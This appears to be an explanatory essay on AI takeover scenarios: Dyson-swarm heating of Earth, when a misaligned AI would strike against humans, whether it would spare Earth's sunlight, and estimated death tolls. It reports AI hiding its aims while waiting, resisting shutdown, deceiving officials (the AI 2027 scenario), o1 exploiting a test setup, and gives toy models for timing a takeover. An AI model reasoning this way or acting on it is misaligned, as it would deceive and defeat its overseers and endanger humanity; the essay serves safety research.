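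A complete shell would have to be much larger to leave Earth habitable. According to Balbi and Lingam's equation, it would need a radius of about eight times Earth's distance from the Sun, between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, to keep the warming below 6°C. Builders who wanted only power would have little reason to build there, because they would need about 440 times as much collecting surface as at Mercury's distance to catch the same sunlight.

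Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a sphere made of solar cells. Solar cells are less efficient when hot, which favours a larger, cooler sphere. According to pv magazine, Peters found that a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would be at about 400 kelvin and have a maximum efficiency of 25 per cent. He concluded that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere was larger than Earth's orbit, and that even then people would have to control the planet's temperature.

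News reports described this result in opposite ways. pv magazine wrote that such a sphere would not endanger life on Earth. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reported that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C. The study's abstract doesn't support pv magazine's claim, because it makes survival depend on temperature control.

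Peters's alternative is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22 per cent of the sphere. It would generate 4 per cent of the Sun's output as electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C, because most of the infrared could escape through the gaps. The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, about two-fifths of the mass of Mercury, but it would supply nearly 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

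### Which orders are possible

An industry that used all its energy on Earth would make large regions too hot to live in after about 10 doublings and start to drive off the planet's water after 12, when it would still be more than 30 doublings short of the Sun's output. If an AI expanded on Earth first and into space later, people could die decades before the Dyson swarm was complete, or a few years before if industry doubled monthly.

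If industry moved into space early, the swarm could become enormous while Earth's climate hardly changed. The first square kilometre of panels in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would supply about three gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. Earth could provide that much power without doubling its energy use, although the self-replicating mining machines might require a larger industrial base.

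An AI trying to build a Dyson swarm quickly might gain little by expanding industry on Earth first. In the simplified Mercury model, starting with 100 times as many panels saves about five years. If Earth's industry doubled every year, growing a hundredfold would take nearly seven years, so starting small would be faster. But the AI could start a swarm while industry on Earth kept growing for other purposes. Waste heat is only one of the by-products that could harm people, and Christiano thinks such by-products matter more for people on Earth than the sphere itself does.

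A complete swarm is unlikely to leave Earth habitable by accident. The builders would have to leave gaps for sunlight, control the planet's temperature or put the collectors very far from the Sun. They could also stop early, as in Peters's partial design. All of these are physically possible, but an AI might not make the effort.

People would also have little warning. Four doublings would take waste heat from matching today's greenhouse forcing to making large regions too hot for people, and that could take four years or four months. A government that still controlled industry could shut it down in that time. If machines were in control, they might have no reason to stop, because many of them could keep working at temperatures that kill people.

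## Would an AI move against humans before building in space?

Industry that overheated the Earth would kill people as a by-product. A misaligned AI might also act against people deliberately because they could interfere with its plans, possibly before it had built anything. It could take control from them, kill them, or take control first and kill them several years later.

### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

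The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that such systems would want more space, time, matter and energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. The robot's goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning they will appear unless designers counteract them.

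Bostrom developed the idea under the name *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, including survival, better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal could find a use for more resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more and more resources to check that it had made them properly, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so. An AI that cared only about one small region could use the rest of the solar system to defend it.

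The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the convergence is so broad. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to preserve those desires and make choices that leave less to chance. But he wouldn't give better than even odds that it would promote its own survival or acquire resources. Random desires may be a poor model of AI systems that companies train to finish long projects, since most projects are easier with more computing power and fail if someone stops them halfway.

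If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, an AI would have reasons both to build a Dyson swarm and to stop people from interfering. Which it did first would depend on the dangers of delaying either and on how much it still needed people.

### Reasons to act early

While people control an AI's data centres, they can switch it off. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares emphasises another danger to the AI, that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a competitor. Even if people had no chance against the first AI themselves, the competitor might. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch everyone closely enough to catch every attempt to build a rival.

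This gives the AI a reason to stop people from building more AI, but killing them is only one way to do that. In a comment on the essay, Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself from serious human interference with far less than a trillionth of its resources. He finds killing more plausible for a weak AI, which might have no other way to be sure people weren't a threat. If he is right, the AI has the strongest reason to kill people when it is weakest, which is also when it most needs human workers.

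Building in space without permission would put such an AI in more danger, because it would reveal the AI's aims while most of its chips were still on Earth, and people could attack or switch off the sites that housed them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that hostile AI systems would first need property where they could run safely. But construction that people had ordered would cause much less alarm. For example, an AI could spend years expanding data centres in orbit while everyone thought it was doing its job.

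People might also act first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the situation as a game in which peace can last only if the AI expects a takeover attempt to leave it worse off. Otherwise, a rational government will expect the attempt and shut the AI down.

Governments may not know which of these situations they are in. The paper cites results showing that verifying an AI's incentives is computationally intractable in general. An AI that hid its aims well might therefore be fairly safe from a pre-emptive shutdown, but one whose aims had begun to show would have reason to act quickly.

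### Reasons to wait

AI systems run on hardware that people make and repair. Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to run the power stations, mines and chip factories, and build new ones. In January 2026 she pointed out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would need to reach this stage before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. She thinks they will more likely than not reach it within ten years, and might within five.

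The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on robotics for years, debated this with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Six years earlier he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, even though they worked well. He thinks humanoid robots have further to go, because their hands are clumsy and a robot that needs a factory repair every week isn't worth using. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so better AI could make them useful fairly quickly.

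Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to manage without people. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. An AI planning to move against humans could also wait until it had learned from the workers. Lee's example is therefore better evidence that an AI would wait than that it could never manage alone.

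Cotra thinks an AI might control the world while still depending on people for important physical work. She suggests a civilization of millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee guesses tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. A mine in Chile that needed a human worker, for example, would need one on site. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

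An AI's dependence on people would end gradually. A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes three stages for any industry. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep producing without people. At *parity*, removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left.

These stages affect how much an AI would lose by killing its workers. If industrial output doubled every year, and kept doing so afterwards, losing 99.9 per cent of it would set the AI back about ten years. A 90 per cent loss would set it back a little over three years, and a 25 per cent loss five months. An AI in no danger would have good reason to wait for supremacy, but one that expected people to shut it down might accept a three-year setback.

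An AI's chance of taking control could also rise if it waited. Cold Takes estimates that a company could use the computing power that trained its first human-level AI to run several hundred million copies for about a year. People would then give AI systems jobs in companies and control of robots and weapons. Hostile systems would be "mostly waiting for an opportunity" and would behave well while their numbers grew.

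### A simple model of waiting

A small calculation can combine these reasons. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let p be the chance that an AI would succeed in taking control if it acted now, and p′ the chance if it acted in a year. Let h be the chance that people stop it or a rival overtakes it in the meantime. Waiting a year improves its overall chance if

(1 − h) × p′ > p

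Suppose the AI's chance of success, p, is 60 per cent now and would be 66 per cent in a year. If the yearly risk, h, is 5 per cent, waiting a year gives a chance of 0.95 × 66, or about 63 per cent, so the AI waits. If h is 20 per cent, waiting gives only 53 per cent, so it acts now. The two choices are equally good when h is about 9 per cent. In general, the AI gains by waiting as long as the yearly percentage growth in p is greater than h, roughly.

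That can't continue for ever, because p can't rise above 100 per cent. Even if waiting n years made success certain, it would help only if (1 − h)^n was greater than p. The table gives the longest wait that could be worthwhile at each level of yearly risk.

| Chance of success now | 1% risk a year | 5% risk a year | 20% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 229 years | 45 years | 10 years |
| 60% | 51 years | 10 years | 2.3 years |
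| 90% | 10 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm takes about 36 years to complete. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of success now would wait that long to take over only if the yearly risk from people was below 1.4 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, the limit would be 0.3 per cent. An AI in that little danger would have almost no need to act against people for its own safety. But if the swarm doubled every month and took 3.7 years to complete, the AI with a 60 per cent chance could tolerate a yearly risk of about 13 per cent.

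In the model, the AI always acts sooner or later, although it might do better by cooperating permanently. According to the abstract of *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010), an AI that is unsure of winning also has less motive to fight. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and permanent cooperation at 70. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent, or above 99 per cent if cooperation is worth 99. Shulman suggests building AI systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they could get by cooperating and by fighting.

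*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a similar case from ecology, where species often live together because each provides something the other needs. The comparison works best while AI systems depend on human labour. Once robots could do all the work, people would need something else to offer, or an agreement that the AI could not simply break.

### How takeoff speed changes the timing

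In a fast takeoff, an AI's chance of success could rise quickly and then level off. Suppose the chance rose from 20 to 90 per cent in three months, while the risk of losing the opportunity by waiting was 20 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent a quarter. The AI would wait those three months. But if another quarter would raise its chance only from 90 to 92 per cent, the added risk would reduce that to 87 per cent, so it would act without waiting longer. It would probably take control years before it had a large industry in space.

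Even after a fast takeoff, a superintelligent AI might have to leave people alive until it had built enough robots to replace them. It could therefore control the world for a long time while still needing human workers. This period would be short if the AI quickly invented a way to make things without a conventional robot industry. Cotra considers this plausible, while Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

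In a slow takeoff, an AI might be at greater risk from its successors than from a government. Suppose an attempt against humans would have a 10 per cent chance of success now and a 13 per cent chance in a year, but the AI had a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by then with a newer model that had other goals. Waiting would reduce its chance of success to 6.5 per cent. If cooperation offered it nothing, it would have reason to act now despite a 90 per cent chance of failure. Several failed attempts would warn people of the danger, while in a fast takeoff they might get no such warning.

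Replacement would matter much less if the new model had the same goals. Each generation could then wait while people handed more work to machines, and the chance of a successful takeover could rise for years. Forethought points out that many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Industrial growth would therefore strengthen the AI's position. If the AI were patient and its power grew slowly, people might see factories on the Moon before any sign of hostility.

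### What if there are several AIs?

A rival gives an AI another reason to hurry. In the earlier example, an AI with a 5 per cent yearly risk preferred to wait. If a rival also had a 10 per cent chance of taking over in the coming year, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent, and the AI would do better to act immediately.

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. Developing a few days faster would barely change how much an AI society could obtain in the long run, but it might let one AI take a larger share from another. An AI competing this way might therefore seize resources people needed or stop protecting their habitat. A two-day lead would give it 22 per cent more industry if industry doubled every week, but only 0.4 per cent more if it doubled every year, so a few days would matter mainly once industry was growing extremely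 fast. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes.

Competition could also lead an AI to build in space sooner. The first AI to reach Mercury might be able to keep others away, and exclusive access to the planet would be worth more than a slightly larger industry on Earth.

Rival AI systems could help people by exposing one another's plans, but they could also make a deal. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power between companies or governments offers little protection if their AI systems have more in common with one another than with people. The AI systems' combined numbers and resources would then matter more than how many owners they had.

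### Three possible orders

Published scenarios differ on whether an AI would move against humans before building in space. Yudkowsky's remark that AI might destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car implies a very early strike, while the economy still looks ordinary. The AI would build industry on Earth and in space afterwards. This would work only if the AI already needed no human workers or could replace them very quickly.

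The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written by forecasters, has a much longer gap. In late 2027 an AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 could perhaps seize power immediately, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it gains influence by giving officials good advice. By the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last plausible chance to control events.

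Industry then grows with their approval. In 2028 the AI manages human workers who build factories, and by the end of the year the new zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree to create a joint successor, which people mistake for a peace agreement in their own interest. The joint AI waits until mid-2030, when the robot economy needs the land where people live, and then kills nearly everyone. Its robots spread through the solar system, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun.

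Those trillions of tons would be only about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass, so even five years after people died, the robots would have used very little of the material available for a complete swarm. The scenario fits the waiting model well, since the AI delays while its chance of success is rising and the risk of discovery is falling. That fit doesn't make the scenario more likely to be true, and its creators, who explored many other branches, say they aren't particularly attached to this one.

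Space industry could also come first, most simply if people asked for it. One reader of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* expects serious robotic work to begin on the Moon, which is closer than Mars and has more useful minerals for starting a robot economy. The comment is about industry, not takeover, but if AI systems expanded this lunar economy under human direction, they could build much of a Dyson swarm before people lost control, or without people ever losing control.

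| Scenario | When people lose control | When people die | When large-scale building in space begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's early strike | While the economy looks ordinary | At about the same time | Afterwards |
| "Race" ending of *AI 2027* | Around the end of 2027 | Mid-2030 | After mid-2030 |
| Space industry first | During construction, afterwards or never | Afterwards or never | Before any takeover |

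### Could a builder of Dyson spheres have displaced humans long before?

Any industry able to build a Dyson sphere would have been powerful enough to displace humanity much earlier. Cotra's account of supremacy supports this. She expects every country's military to depend entirely on AI and robots once they are better than people at every physical task, including mining and sending things into space. AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to. In the Mercury model, the collectors match humanity's present energy use about 27 years before the swarm is complete.

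The inference is strong as a claim about ability, provided that the machines act together. They might not, since a mining system near Mercury and an automated army on Earth might have different owners and different goals. The inference is weaker as a prediction, because an AI might spend 27 years able to displace people without having a reason to do so. People might still be useful to it, or they might not be in its way because it had kept its industry away from Earth.

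An AI that was indifferent to humans could leave them alive until construction of the Dyson sphere was well under way, then block their sunlight during the last few doublings of the sphere's size. Some people conclude instead that anyone still alive at that stage would also survive the rest of construction, which is reasonable if they had survived because the AI cared about them.

### How much evidence is there?

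Whether an AI would move against humans before building in space depends heavily on how long it would need human labour. Cotra's central estimate is under ten years and Lee's is 50. If Lee is right, an AI with a 60 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent yearly risk would do better to take control decades before it became self-sufficient and keep people working. If Cotra is right, it might need people for only a few years after taking control, or not at all.

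The model's other inputs are harder to estimate. Nobody has observed a superintelligence make a serious takeover attempt, so there is no record of successes and failures for calculating p. The yearly risk depends on how well people could detect hidden aims and how willing they would be to shut down systems they relied on.

Years of good behaviour would not prove that an AI is safe either, because a hostile AI waiting for its chance could behave the same way. Cold Takes expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may avoid doomed attacks for years and then quickly start fighting when they see a chance of winning.

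AI's dependence on human labour is easier to observe. Cotra suggests asking how today's misaligned AI systems would try to become self-sufficient, then watching for those steps. Governments and companies could also track how many people each part of the chip and power industries still needs, and how long it would run without them.

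## Would an AI leave Earth its sunlight?

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that the solar system is too big for an AI to bother with Earth, because an AI that could draw on the whole Sun would have no use for the tiny share of light that falls on one planet. That share is easy to calculate, but it's much harder to say whether an AI would give it up.

### The price of the sunlight

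By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / (4d²)

Earth's radius R is 6.37 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is 150 billion metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. If a swarm doubled every year, leaving Earth that light would delay the swarm by about a fiftieth of a second.

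The gap would have to be larger than Earth's share of the sphere, because light from every part of the Sun's face must reach Earth. In a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would be about 860,000 kilometres across and would take up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, 30,000 times Earth's share. The builders could place more collectors farther out to catch most of the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth. They would also have to shield Earth from the swarm's infrared.

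Keeping people alive without Earth would take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of food energy, although growing the food would take more.

| What the AI gives up | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-15 |
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^-14 |
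| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| A simple gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 5 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^-5 |

### Why a small price may still be too high

Yudkowsky replied to the argument from size in 2024 by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to that fortune, comes to $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it; he would also have to want to. Giving at random wouldn't help much either, because he could give away $77 only about 2.2 billion times, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

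Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters to the argument. An AI that didn't care about people would be slightly better off without the gap, so it wouldn't leave one. If it did care, people could survive even in a much smaller solar system, because the 800 gigawatts they need is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

Some readers objected that Arnault gives large sums to charity, but he chooses the causes, which is Yudkowsky's point. The objection would be stronger if an AI were especially likely to choose humanity as a cause, perhaps because humans built it.

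The reply also depends on the assumption that some AI would try to take all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider that AI a failure and build another. Companies train AI systems to solve hard problems, which he thinks makes them persistent. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a mistake in the test setup, started the program itself and made it output the answer.

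He also argues that if an AI's goals have a hundred parts, one of them will probably be something it can always get a little more of by using more energy. He adds that even an AI that makes little effort itself might build a hard-working one to serve it.

One reader replied with the example of HexHex, an AI that plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning, and once it is sure to win, it often takes a slow route to victory. This suggests that an AI can play well without grabbing every small advantage. But HexHex still wins, and an AI that was slow to use the Sun's energy might still use all of it in the end. The o1 test is also limited evidence, since persistence at an assigned task doesn't show that a system wants unlimited resources.

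### Could people pay for it?

People might hope to buy their sunlight by working for the AI. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result called comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and 15 of the hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

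The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. It doesn't show whether Freedonia would gain more by taking the land, and it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. Suppose a worker needs 100 watts of food and a machine can do the same job on 10 watts. An AI would pay the worker no more than the 10 watts the machine uses, and the worker would starve.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* agrees that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone or keeps wages above a given level. Cars replaced many working horses, and far fewer horses are alive today as a result. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will do better than horses because people and AI are imperfect substitutes, and because humans who own AI systems will spend their new wealth on things other humans make. It says this isn't mathematically certain. The argument is reasonable for an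 economy in which people still own the machines, but after an AI takeover those wealthy customers would have lost their property too.

### What an indifferent AI would take

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI could use both the Sun and life on Earth for energy. If it didn't care about living things, it would burn them for fuel whenever they held more energy than it took to collect them. Any life it left alone would freeze when the AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart.

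Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning the biosphere would release about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If that is right, the Sun's total output matches the energy in all life on Earth in less than half a millisecond. The biosphere might be worth burning while the AI still depended on energy from Earth, but it would hardly matter to an AI with a large swarm. At that stage, the loss of sunlight is the more serious danger.

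An AI might also want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that the ultimate limit on a computer's speed rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted to turn the Sun into computers would have to give up nearly all the nearby matter to keep it shining, a far greater sacrifice than one part in 2.2 billion of its light. Supplying people with artificial light would take far fewer resources. But the Sun is only one of about a hundred billion stars in the galaxy, so an AI that expected to reach the others might not mind leaving this one alone.

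Soares's conclusion follows if the AI is completely indifferent to people, because any net gain is then a reason to take what they need. It could be wrong if the AI cares about people even slightly.

### Christiano's answer

Christiano thinks an AI would probably gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that most of this gain would come from saving time. Building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year.

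An AI that wanted to settle other galaxies would lose some of them by delaying, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light years, and this distance shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume within reach shrinks three times as fast in percentage terms, so a year's delay would put about one part in five billion of it out of reach. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

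Leaving Earth its sunlight would take so little of an AI's resources that even a faint preference for doing so can be enough. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano argues that most human societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, sparing people they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that made it in many ways. A faint preference for people to die would be just as decisive, so he thinks the debate should be about which preferences AI systems are likely to have.

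He still thinks billions of people might well die in a takeover. As the previous section explained, AI systems at war with one another might need to expand as fast as possible, and a weak AI might kill people to win. Competition can make even a short delay a serious disadvantage. Suppose two equal AI systems double their industry every month, and one stops expanding for a month to protect people. It ends up with a third of their combined industry instead of half. Both would do better to agree on a pause, if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

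An AI might also want Earth in particular, perhaps for a giant data centre. It might dislike people, or it might be impatient. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by about one part in 1,200, roughly 50 million times the loss calculated for a patient AI. Christiano's low estimate of the loss therefore assumes an AI that is patient and doesn't have to race.

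### What would it mean to care a little?

Soares answered that he had been writing only about an AI that was utterly indifferent to people. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But the AI might prefer an improved imitation to the people who already exist, and he would count replacing them as killing them. Similarly, people who love nature might preserve a forest but remove the suffering of its animals if they had the power, and end up with something very different from the original.

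Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. They think the right kind of caring is a narrow target that companies are unlikely to hit by rushing.

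A different problem comes up in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. A commenter imagines a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about people might never devote any resources to them, because there would always be something it wanted more.

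Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one to spare Earth. If it values each additional galaxy as much as the last, it will spare Earth only if it values people more than everything it could do with a whole galaxy, which would be a strong preference. But if the value it gets from galaxies grows with the logarithm of their number, losing one reduces that value by only about a billionth, and a very weak preference for people is enough.

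Greenblatt says his argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns like these. He uses "slight caring" to mean that an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people, however much it had. He thinks an AI might respect the wishes of beings that already exist, rather than caring only about how the universe's matter is arranged. Similarly, most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it.

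Christiano's argument works for an AI that has this kind of respect or sets aside a small budget for people, but not for one that compares people with the best other use of each galaxy. Humans show that intelligent beings can have such respect, but they evolved while depending on one another. Nobody knows whether training gives AI systems a similar respect that would last as they became superintelligent.

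### Might someone else pay?

Even an AI that didn't care about people might keep them because it could one day meet aliens who valued humanity and would trade for it. Shulman adds that people could be worth keeping for scientific study, or because the AI was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

Christiano suggests a stranger version of the argument. Humans who kept control of their own AI, perhaps in another part of reality, could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward it if it treats people well. A real AI that had taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare people just in case. Philosophers call this kind of bargain acausal trade, because each party acts on its reasoning about the other without communicating.

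Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. But he has called one form of the acausal argument "mumbojumbo", and in 2025 he doubted that either kind of trade was as likely as Greenblatt believed. He added that most of these outcomes would involve a step people would ordinarily call death.

Buyers might also want different things. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet. That argument becomes much weaker if many gods make conflicting demands. Some aliens might pay for a free human civilization, while others might prefer an untouched copy in storage. An AI that didn't yet know its buyers could scan everyone and decide later. Greenblatt thinks the highest bidder is unlikely to want something that people would consider as bad as death,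 and that keeping people physically alive wouldn't take many more resources than storing them.

These arguments assume that the AI is patient and takes very unusual bargains seriously. It would also have to work out the arguments before it killed anyone, which a weak AI fighting for control might not do.

### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people would die on average, and human extinction would be about 25 per cent likely. The average covers outcomes from almost no deaths to the death of everyone. He calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

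He gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both its own preferences and trade. He also gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was caught in a race or never got around to acting on it. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that small motives protect people from the growth of industry. Small motives would protect people much less from a violent takeover.

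| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of industry | 25% | 15% |
| AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not given | 5% |

The last row applies if industry hasn't already caused extinction. In that case, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average. He points out that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Commenters replied that people who seize a country generally need someone to govern and want to avoid foreign sanctions, whereas an AI with enough robots might not need subjects or trading partners.

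In the later discussion, Greenblatt became less optimistic about industrial growth, raising the chance that it would kill most people to about 35 per cent and the chance of something like extinction to about 25 per cent. He put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would lead it to do so at about 75 per cent, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. A reader of the same essay, who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument and disagreed only about motives, put the chance of an AI caring even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

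An earlier estimate was more pessimistic about the worst cases. In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter who was almost certainly Greenblatt (another participant calls him Ryan) gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and thought everyone would die in two-thirds of those cases. He later lowered the 50 per cent to about 20 per cent, and gave about a 40 per cent chance that more than half of all people would die.

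In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to cause either few deaths or nearly total extinction. His estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. He argues that people would fight an AI that tried to boil the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage while they work, but deaths can rise very quickly once they fail. He also compares takeovers to airliner crashes, which rarely kill about half of those on board.

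Levin makes a good case that partial survival would be unstable during a war, but his argument is weaker if people lose control without noticing. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, for example, people don't fight because they believe the AI is helping them. An AI that had gained complete control this way could spare as many people as it liked.

These figures are guesses, not estimates from records of past takeovers, and they don't measure exactly the same thing. Levin groups extinction with cases where a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo. Greenblatt counts scanning someone's brain against their wishes as death, unless they would accept it on reflection. It would be a mistake to treat an average of the figures as more reliable than the guesses themselves.

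### Alive, but where and with what say?

An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand industry at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then let the oceans boil. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Keeping industry from destroying Earth would cause a longer delay, probably less than a year and almost certainly less than three years.

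On the earlier calculation, an AI willing to give up one part in ten billion of its resources could accept a month's delay but not a year's. It would build the shelters and take the planet. Scanning people and running them as software might use even fewer resources, though many would regard that as dying.

Surviving an AI takeover would not give people any control over the future. Greenblatt's definition of takeover requires AI systems to have seized effectively all power, so even in the 75 per cent of cases where humanity avoids extinction, people would have only the power the AI allows them. Soares compares the best of these outcomes to life as zoo animals. Yudkowsky and Soares think confining people to a "terrarium" while an AI used the rest of the universe would still be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

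People might have a lot of freedom or very little. Shulman thinks an AI could let them keep advanced technology and travel beyond the solar system without giving up much. Even assigning several superintelligent police systems to each person would take far less than a trillionth of its resources. People might then run their own towns and choose their own work, but have no influence over anything the AI considered important.

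Shulman and Soares disagree about how much this difference matters to the public. Shulman believes most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so he objects to telling them that death is almost certain if the evidence doesn't support it. Soares cares most about the long-term future, and suspects that most people would too if they thought about it carefully. Greenblatt doubts that the exact death toll should change what anyone does now, because losing control would be terrible even if everyone survived.

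People living under a gap in a Dyson swarm would also have no way to keep it open. If they had no power over the AI, their sunlight would last only as long as the AI, and any successor it built, still wanted them to have it.

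## Why does a slow takeoff not guarantee that humans survive?

A slow takeoff would give humanity more time before it lost control of AI. The extra time would reduce the danger only if people used it to fix the problems, and some of the dangers grow with time.

### What the extra time is good for

In a slow takeoff, weak AI systems come years before powerful ones. If a weak system misbehaves, people get a warning from a failure they can survive and can correct the fault in the next system. If finding and correcting a serious fault took six months, a ten-year takeoff would leave time for 20 corrections, but a three-month takeoff would end before the first was ready.

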